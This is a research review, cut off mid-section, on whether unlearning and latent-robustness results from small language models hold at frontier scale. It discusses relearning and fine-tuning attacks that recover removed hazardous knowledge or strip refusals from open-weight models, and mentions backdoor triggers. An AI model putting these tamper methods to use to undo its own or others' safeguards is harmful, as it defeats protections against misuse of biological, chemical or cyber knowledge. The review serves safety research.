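# Do unlearning and latent robustness results on small models transfer to frontier scale?

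## What is being tested, and what would transfer to larger models mean?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as the text of a copyrighted novel or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Latent robustness training is meant to keep a model behaving safely when something disturbs its internal workings. Both matter most for the largest and most capable models, because these could give the most help to someone planning harm. Most published experiments use much smaller models, with 20 million to 8 billion parameters, and it is an open question how many of their findings hold for the largest ones.

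A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining uses a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make the model refuse harmful requests. When the finished model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called hidden or latent activations, which feed the next layer. These activations change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed.

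Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the defining problem of open-weight safety, because a safeguard must survive whatever strangers do to the model. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives changes to the model's weights or activations.

### Unlearning as a trade between two losses

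A developer who wants a model to forget something needs a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, the data on which performance should stay. The ideal result, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define it, is the model one would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. That is usually far too expensive, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model and hope to land nearby. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common form as

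$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, $\ell_r$ rises as it loses things it should keep, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The methods differ mostly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

Gradient ascent simply runs training backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$. With an ordinary training loss as the retain term, the two parts are

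$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right], \qquad \ell_r = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the forget term can always fall further. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of constant size, which keeps pushing the parameters away from where they started. When they ran gradient ascent without a retain term on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, the model soon produced gibberish.

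Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets. At the start, $r$ and the weight are both 1. When the continuation is a hundred times less probable than at the start, the weight at $\beta=1$ is about 0.02, so the example contributes very little to the update. At $\beta=0.1$ the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. With the retain loss added, NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data, while earlier methods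 struggled to forget a tenth of it.

### Methods that act on activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and goes after the activations. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also built the test in the title, 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one intermediate layer, and $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model at the same layer. Then

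$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random and $c$ scales it up. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a version in which $\mathbf{u}$ has length one, its elements come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the target stays the same throughout training. The later layers therefore receive a meaningless vector instead of useful features on forget text, while their input on retain text stays the same as before. In an earlier form of the method, which had a different forget target, Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. Every other layer kept its parameters, which is relevant to how easily the knowledge returns.

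Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, drops the random target. It turns the activations on harmful text $x_s$ until they stand at right angles to what they were before, and holds the activations on benign text $x_r$ still:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_s),\,M_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\left\|M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_r)-M_\theta(x_r)\right\|_2 .$$

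The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss stops pushing the vectors apart once they are perpendicular. Over $T$ training steps, the loss weights follow $c_s=\alpha(1-t/2T)$ and $c_r=\alpha t/2T$, so training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with the two terms weighted equally. The method is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it, whatever prompt led to it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of the tested attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

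Latent adversarial training (LAT) sets two optimisers against each other. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a part $f_{\theta_1}$ that turns the input into activations and a part $g_{\theta_2}$ that turns activations into an output, and train on

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

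The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most disrupts the desired output $y_i$. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model still produces $y_i$ under that perturbation. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that nobody thought to test, and they say explicitly that they don't mean an attacker who can reach the activations. In some configurations, the method made a model more susceptible to a hidden trigger planted in its training.

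In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version in which the inner step minimises the loss on a particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$, usually by perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once. They added this to other methods, including RMU, and searched for a suitable perturbation bound $\epsilon$ in every experiment. An $\epsilon$ that suits a 7B model may not be equivalent in a network with wider layers and differently scaled activations, so a test of transfer has to define what counts as the same method at a larger size.

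### What a relearning test shows

A model that fails every question about the forget set may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped revealing it, and more questions of the same kind will not show which. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on invented biographies and then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. The models still completed the biographies when given the opening, with a score that never fell below 98%.

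In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data from the forgotten domain and measures how fast the ability returns. The natural comparison is a model that never had the knowledge. If unlearning removed the knowledge, both models have to learn it from scratch and should need roughly the same amount of fine-tuning. If unlearning only hid it, fine-tuning just has to make it accessible again, and the unlearned model will need much less, whether measured in tokens, compute or share of pretraining.

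Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made this comparison for medical knowledge, using models pretrained on text from which they had removed medical content. The RMU models initially predicted medical text worse than the filtered models did, so by an ordinary score they had forgotten more. Under fine-tuning their loss dropped almost at once, and at the largest size they reached the level of an untreated model on fewer tokens than any of the filtered models. This fits a view that Sheshadri and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both take from earlier work, that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely intact.

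Fine-tuning a model on forgotten facts may teach them afresh, so a better test is to fine-tune on some of the facts and check for others that cannot be inferred from them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) does this, in one case with randomly assigned birthdays that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Recovery was high after RMU but stayed below 35% after two of the other methods. A likely explanation is that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply than facts from pretraining, though one dataset provides only a hint of this. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning before removing them, so success there may overstate how well a method works.

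Quick recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but slow recovery shows only that one particular attack was slow, which a badly chosen learning rate is enough to cause. A large model can therefore look robust just because testers reused settings from a small one. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford picked the learning rate that restored the ability fastest for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi (2026) in *DETER*, a study of models that undergo unlearning steps during pretraining. In *TAMPERBENCH*, which tests whether refusals survive, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) searched over 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. Refusals broke down in all 21 models, including published versions with circuit breaking and with LAT, and every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 out of 1.

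### How small the test models are

The main experiments cover the model sizes below. The largest unlearning runs on recent models come from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), which applies gradient ascent, NPO and other methods to Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B.

| Study | Parameters | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M, 50M, 124M, 210M; also 7B | Small ones trained from scratch on invented biographies; the 7B an existing model |
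| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Trained from scratch, with and without medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113M, 224M, 521M, 1.03B | Trained from scratch, medical text as the target |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | Trained from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology |
| Casper and colleagues | up to 7B | Existing models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues; Zou and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Existing chat models |
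| Li and colleagues | 7B and 34B | Existing chat models |
| *Making LLMs Truly Forget* | 27B and 31B | Existing models |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B; a few runs at 32B and 70B | Existing models |

Measuring a scaling trend requires models that differ mainly in size, and the series of such models stop at 1.8B. Above that, comparisons across sizes usually rely on existing models that also differ in data, training recipe and age. The 32B and 70B runs of Hossain and colleagues are preliminary and cover ordinary safety-trained models. Fine-tuning strips refusals from these models about as thoroughly as from 8B models, but the runs don't show how LAT or circuit breaking would fare at that size.

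Parameter counts also understate differences in scale. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the 6.9B models of O'Brien and colleagues, trained on 550 billion tokens, each took about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations. The largest model of Glarou and Jaggi, trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, took about $1.3\times10^{20}$. Each O'Brien model therefore has almost seven times the parameters of the Glarou and Jaggi model but took about 180 times the compute. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues say their models do not compete with the best of similar size.

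The size gap between these models and frontier models is hard to express as a single ratio. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but a developer that offers a model only through its own service need not disclose the number. The largest open model in the table, Llama-3-70B, dates from 2024 and appears only in those preliminary runs.

The gap in ability is perhaps the more serious one, because the controlled experiments mostly remove a stand-in for dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their target because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. By contrast, in a 2025 case they cite, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because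 it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

### Four grades of transfer

"The result transfers" can mean several things of very different strength. Let $q(m,N)$ be the measured effect of method $m$ on a model of size $N$, compared with leaving the model alone. It might be the extra relearning cost, or the drop in accuracy on the forget set. For a small size $N_S$ and a large size $N_L$, the claims in rising order are:

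1. Existence. The method still does something at the larger size: $q(m,N_L)$ differs from zero by more than the noise between repeated runs.
2. Direction. The effect has the same sign at both sizes, so a method that made relearning harder still makes it harder.
3. Ranking. Methods keep their order: if $q(a,N_S)>q(b,N_S)$, then $q(a,N_L)>q(b,N_L)$.
4. Magnitude. A formula fitted to small models alone predicts $q(m,N_L)$ to within an error stated in advance.

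If we count doing nothing as a method with $q=0$, a stable ranking guarantees a stable direction, and a precise enough prediction of magnitude guarantees everything else. None of these guarantees holds in reverse.

An effect that is the sum of opposing parts can appear in both small and large models but change sign between them. Hossain and colleagues found such a reversal between model families. After tampering, Qwen3 models that had gone through post-training (the fine-tuning that makes a raw model into an assistant) were generally less harmful than the raw versions. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were typically more harmful. The Llama assistants refused about as often as the raw models but wrote better answers when they complied, while the Qwen3 assistants refused more and answered less well. Model size could reverse an effect like this as easily as model family does. A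 larger network might store a fact in more places (redundancy), which would make removal harder, but it might also keep wanted and unwanted features further apart (less entanglement), which would make removal easier.

Finding that an effect exists in a larger model and has the same direction also shows little about how methods rank there, sometimes because nobody has compared them. The early form of RMU reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% in a 7B model and from 76.3% to 30.9% in a 34B model, so its effect on that benchmark has the same direction at both sizes. Li and colleagues found three rival methods weak at 7B and did not run them at 34B, so it is unknown whether the ranking would have held.

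Where researchers ran several methods at several sizes, the ranking changed with size. Glarou and Jaggi start from models pretrained without the most medical documents and measure how many tokens of medical fine-tuning it takes to match an unfiltered model. At 113M parameters, adding RMU multiplied that number by 1.34, and filtering single tokens instead of whole documents multiplied it by 1.26. At 224M the factors were 1.43 and 1.51, which put token filtering ahead. The margins are small and each figure averages only three fine-tuning runs, so the reversal may be partly noise, though token filtering stayed ahead at the two larger sizes. If two methods' effects grow at different rates, their ranking will reverse at some size, and a ranking measured below that size will be wrong above it.

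A method can keep the same rank at every model size while the size of its effect remains hard to predict from smaller models. DETER, which inserts gradient-ascent steps on medical text throughout pretraining, came first in the same test at every size, with factors of 3.05, 4.07, 13.53 and 20.36 from the smallest model to the largest. A power law drawn through the two smallest models would predict about 5.8 at 521M, less than half the measured value, and about 7.7 at 1.03B, where the measured value was about 20 even though Glarou and Jaggi had used a gentler suppression setting for that model. The error is reassuring because DETER did better than predicted, but the direction of the error could not have been known from the first two points. These extrapolations are also short, since all four models lie within a factor of about nine in parameters, while a 70B model is 68 times the size of the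 largest.

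## Why might model size change the outcome?

Redundancy and entanglement would have opposite effects on unlearning as models grow. A third mechanism, sample efficiency, could help or hinder unlearning, because larger models learn more from each training example, which helps both a developer removing an ability and an attacker restoring it. Most of the direct evidence on all three comes from experiments at a single model size, which can show that a mechanism exists but not whether it gets stronger or weaker in larger models.

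### More copies to erase

Suppose a network holds $k$ copies of a fact, any one of which is enough to produce it, and an unlearning method erases each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that some trace survives is

$$P(\text{survival}) = 1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 0.10 for one copy, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten. To bring the five-copy network back down to 0.10, the method would have to erase each copy with probability 0.979. Its failure rate per copy would have to drop from one in 10 to about one in 48.

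The result depends heavily on the copies being independent. If they all rely on one early step, such as recognising a person's name, then disabling that step disables every copy, and the probability of survival stays at 0.10 for any $k$. The shared step could also come late, where the copies feed into the answer. Blocking the answer there stops the model from stating the fact, which is enough to lower the forgetting loss. A loss such as NPO's then produces almost no gradient to erase the copies, so they all remain in the weights.

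Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning often leaves a pretrained ability intact, at least in networks simple enough to analyze in detail. They describe the ability as a function $f$ and fine-tuning as the addition of a second function $g$, which they call a wrapper, so that the model computes $g(f(x))$. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count a letter in a string, almost always the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b on strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The network could get the right answers by counting a and adding one, and it seems to have learned roughly that. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore its ability to count a.

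Jain and colleagues also trained language models on simple English stories and then tried to remove the ability to write plot twists. In two of the runs, 12% of the model's stories still had a twist afterwards, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining, so the three can be compared fairly. The researchers then fine-tuned all three to write twists. After 30 steps, the two models that had once had the ability included twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 81% and 69%, against 44%. The control caught up by 3,000 steps. A higher learning rate sometimes did change the underlying computation, so fine-tuning does not always produce only a wrapper. These comparisons vary the learning rate and the pretraining data, not model size.

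A related idea is that unlearning adds one shared inhibitor, which fine-tuning on any part of the forget set will remove. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) first tested this on a toy classifier that had unlearned two groups of points, A and B. Retraining on B alone raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. They then unlearned the groups in stages, first A while retaining B and then both together, so that the network would need more than one inhibitor. Retraining on B now raised accuracy on A to only 30%. Staged unlearning also made RMU harder to undo on Zephyr-7B, though the improvement was smaller against fine-tuning on raw text than on test questions.

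In another of their toy experiments, relearning spread from one part of the forget set to the rest in a transformer with a single attention layer, but hardly at all in one with no layers beyond its embeddings. This suggests that depth may matter, but it is weak evidence about the effect of going from 32 layers to 100, and the language-model experiments all use the same 7B model.

### What unlearning changes inside an 8B model

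Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the same fragility in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and orders them by how much the vectors vary along each one. On forget text, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest. Write $h_o$ for the activations before unlearning, $h_u$ for those after unlearning and $h_r$ for those after relearning. For the direction $v_k$, the share of the change that relearning reverses is

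$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

A value of 1 means full reversal. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, where recovery was often above 90%. Recovery was much lower along minor components. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and for forget sets of different sizes.

Their explanation is that dominant components carry structure shared by many texts, so fine-tuning on some forgotten examples restores these components for the other examples too. They derive that a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ recovers about $1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2 T)$ of its change after $T$ steps of relearning, where $c$ is a constant. When a dominant component has recovered 95% of its change, a component with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only about 3%.

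The derivation treats the activations as a linear function of the parameters, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that weights still change a lot during training, even in networks wider than any used in practice. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting values for a larger model.

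Xiao and colleagues used the finding to design a method that removes the mean and the largest components from the activations before computing the forgetting loss, so that unlearning has to act on the smaller components. They tested it by fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten computer-security questions and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. Some of the runs below start from RMU and some from MLP Breaking, which, like circuit breaking, turns activations away from their original direction. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. SAM favours weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. The original model scored 57.6% on the computer-security questions.

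| Method | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 | 25.1 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 2.3 |

These results support the diagnosis better than the remedy. Targeting minor components barely helped plain RMU. It did help when combined with CIR, but SAM helped more on these questions and less on questions about biology and the dates of historical events. The held-out set is also only about 40 questions (a fifth of 203), so differences of a few points don't mean much.

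Xiao and colleagues did not vary model size, but they repeated the test on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. After MLP Breaking with CIR, relearning regained 17.0 points on Llama, 13.7 on Qwen and 4.0 on Gemma. A difference this large between model families could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. It is also unknown whether the tail of minor components gets longer in wider networks. If the tail does get longer and holds usable knowledge, ordinary unlearning would leave more behind in larger models, much as the toy calculation with copies predicts.

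### More room to keep subjects apart

Entanglement predicts the opposite. A single step of gradient ascent is enough to show what the overlap between wanted and unwanted features costs. Let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the ordinary training losses on forget and retain data. A step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta\nabla L_f$. To first order, the retain loss changes by

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r = \eta\,\|\nabla L_f\|\,\|\nabla L_r\|\cos\varphi,$$

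where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are perpendicular, the model forgets at no cost to the retain data. If the cosine is positive, the retain loss rises. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) goes further and shows, in a first-order analysis, that the dot product determines the minimum retain performance a developer must give up for a given amount of forgetting.

The approximation seems to work for real models, at least over one step. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests it on Llama-3.2-3B with a different pair of losses, one that preserves existing behaviour and one for a new task. It uses descent steps, so the signs are reversed. When the cosine was negative, a step on the first loss made the second worse, and when the cosine was close to zero, the step made little difference.

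For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine is exactly $1/d$, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one and all have the same average. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.031 for $d=1{,}024$ and 0.008 for $d=16{,}384$, which are plausible widths (the number of entries in an activation vector) for a small and a very large language model. If the gradient and the step pointed in random directions and had the same lengths in both models, the side effects would be about a quarter as large in the larger model.

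Real gradients are not random like those in the toy case, though. A gradient has one entry for every parameter, so two random gradients in a model with a billion parameters would have a cosine of about 0.00003. If real gradients were like that, unlearning would have almost no side effects even in small models. But in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 12 points.

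Direct measurements also show that forgetting conflicts with retention. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compared the gradients of the forgetting and retain objectives and found a negative average cosine for every method it tested. Because forgetting reverses the ordinary loss, a negative cosine here means that forgetting harms retention. *AIM* (2026) found an average cosine of about −0.12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. Random directions in only a million dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude. The first paper compares methods and the second covers one model, so neither shows whether the conflict changes with model size.

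Part of the overlap comes from the data. Texts on different subjects share grammar, phrasing and format, and a model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2-7B chat model forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU, then fine-tuned it separately on two datasets. One contained other facts about the same ten authors. The other contained questions asking for the names of different authors, worded like the forgotten questions. These questions brought back more of the forgotten names, and their gradients were closely aligned with those of the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts about the same authors brought back nothing.

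Rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning reduced both this recovery and the damage to the model's other abilities. Yoon and colleagues ran a check on a Phi model but did not test a series of model sizes. Their result suggests that extra width would not remove all entanglement, because two questions with the same wording will need much of the same processing in a network of any size.

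### Superposition

Crowding is another source of overlap, and it gives a clearer reason to expect model size to matter. Many researchers think of a feature, such as a text's language or topic, as a direction in a network's activation space. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. In superposition, the network represents more than $m$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly. An edit along one feature's direction then also affects the features that overlap with it.

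Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result that among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ when there are many more vectors than dimensions. They then measured the overlaps in four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, as the geometry predicts. This is the widest range of sizes in any of the evidence on mechanisms, but the vectors they measured were those of the output layer, which has one for each token in the vocabulary. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, such measurements don't identify what happens in the rest of the network. Knowledge about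 biology or computer security presumably depends mostly on the layers in between.

Greater width also reduces overlap only modestly. Liu and colleagues infer from an earlier series of models that the number of parameters grows with width $m$ as about $m^{2.52}$. By that rule, a model with a thousand times as many parameters is only about 15 times as wide, and its typical overlap is about a quarter as large. They also note that growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to come mainly from adding layers. If so, going from the largest open models in these experiments to frontier models would reduce overlap even less.

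Larger models may also use their extra capacity to represent more features. In a toy network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found a critical width below which the network represents only some features and above which it represents them all. A large model could therefore store information that a small one does not, depending partly on how often that information appears in training, and the developer would have more to remove. Above the critical width, the toy network's error fell in inverse proportion to width but rose with roughly the square of the number of features active at once. If larger models activate more features for each text, they lose some of the benefit of width.

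### Does separation grow with size in trained networks?

Experiments on catastrophic forgetting offer a more direct test. A network learns one task and then another, and researchers measure how much of the first it loses. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) showed that overlap between the two tasks' features can cause this loss. Rotating the second task's features until they were perpendicular to the first's kept the network's predictions on the first task constant throughout training on the second, even though the weights of its last layer changed considerably.

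*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks. The entanglement argument depends on this. But *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* found that wide networks forgot less mainly because they had learned the tasks less well and so had less to forget. Training them to high accuracy increased the forgetting.

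The effect of model size seems to depend heavily on pretraining. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers of several sizes on about 14 million images, then trained them on five classes of object followed by five others. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Larger models also had less overlap between their representations of different classes. Networks of another type, without pretraining, showed no clear trend with size in either forgetting or overlap. At one size, their average overlap was 0.907, compared with 0.466 after pretraining. A size trend from toy networks without pretraining may therefore be a poor guide to language models.

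The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Ramasesh and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on them and did not find the regular scaling they had seen with images. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned language models of several sizes on science questions and found the same trade-off at every size: higher accuracy on the new task came with a substantial loss on earlier benchmarks. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. One exception was citation behaviour, where small models lost more. Pooling families may hide a trend, for the reason illustrated by Xiao and colleagues' three 8B and 9B models, but if larger language models had much less entanglement, these results would probably show it more clearly.

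These experiments all measure accidental forgetting, and their implications for unlearning are mixed. A model that keeps subjects well separated should lose less of its general ability when a developer tries to remove one of them. But it should also be harder to make the model forget that subject by training it on something else.

### Learning more from each example

The third mechanism is the speed of relearning. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), earlier work on transfer found that the benefit of pretraining for a new task rises consistently with the number of parameters. Relearning is such a task, and it may be faster still because some of the knowledge remains in the model. An attacker with a fixed amount of data should therefore recover more from a larger model. The developer has the same advantage when unlearning, but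 only once, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights can try repeatedly.

Work on intrinsic dimension suggests one reason why fine-tuning large models is so easy. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a small random subspace of the parameters. Starting from pretrained parameters $\theta_0$, they set

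$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z), \qquad z\in\mathbb{R}^d,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random projection, and trained only the $d$ numbers in $z$. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that achieves 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives their estimates for two tasks, one with about 3,700 training examples and one with about 363,000. Both ask whether two texts mean the same thing.

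| Model | Sentence pairs | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, yet 207 numbers were enough for it to learn the first task reasonably well. In both the BERT and RoBERTa families, the larger model needed fewer numbers than the smaller one. The number also tended to fall with size across a wider set of existing models, though those models also differed in their training. The one exception came from a simpler version of the measure that doesn't adjust each layer separately. On that version, BERT-Large needed 2,493 numbers for sentence pairs, while BERT-Base needed 1,861.

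Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that its intrinsic dimension kept falling over 200,000 updates, even though its size stayed the same. Frontier models have both more parameters and much more training, so on this evidence a very small change should be enough to alter their behaviour. That would fit the wrapper account, and it would make wrappers in large models easy to add and easy to remove. However, this extrapolates from classification tasks on models that are now small and old. Intrinsic dimension also counts directions, not examples or training steps, so a task with a low value could still take many tokens to learn.

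Larger models tend to learn from less data, which makes it harder to test whether they also store knowledge more redundantly. If a large model regains a removed ability with half as many tokens as a small one, it may have kept more copies of the knowledge, or it may learn everything twice as fast. Comparing each model with one of the same size that never had the knowledge separates these explanations, because the comparison model also learns faster at the larger size. If the large comparison model needs half as many tokens as the small one, faster learning is enough to explain the result. If it needs more than half as many, the large unlearned model got a bigger head start than the small one from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

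## Are larger models easier or harder to make forget?

The most direct way to study the effect of size is to unlearn the same material from several models in one family and test them immediately, before anyone tries to restore it. Two studies did this and seem to disagree. Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models keep more of the facts they should have forgotten. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) found that about the same amount remains at every size, while larger models keep more of their useful abilities. The studies can both be right because they tested different kinds of knowledge in different ways, but the evidence for each size trend is weaker than it first appears.

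The optimistic view, that larger models are easier to make forget, dates back to early work on unlearning in language models. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang et al., 2022) used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters forget 200-token passages from their training data. The larger models lost little or none of their general ability.

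Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once two scores were no higher than the model's average on text it had never seen. One is memorisation accuracy,

$$\mathrm{MA}(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})=x_t\},$$

the share of tokens in the passage $x$ that the model's top guess gets right. The other measures how much of the rest of the passage the model reproduces when given openings of different lengths. The bar moves with the model. If a large model guesses 50% of the tokens in unseen text and a small one 35%, the large model can still guess half of the passage and count as having forgotten it. That is fair, since a model that had never seen the passage would do as well. But both scores concern one exact string, and a model could pass while still stating the same fact in other words.

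### Answers disappear but facts remain

Krishnan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies. The training data included all the biographies but questions and answers about only half of the people. Each model still scored around 80% on questions about the other half, so it could answer questions using facts from the biographies. The researchers then unlearned questions about one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using gradient ascent or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. They did not use the biographies in the unlearning.

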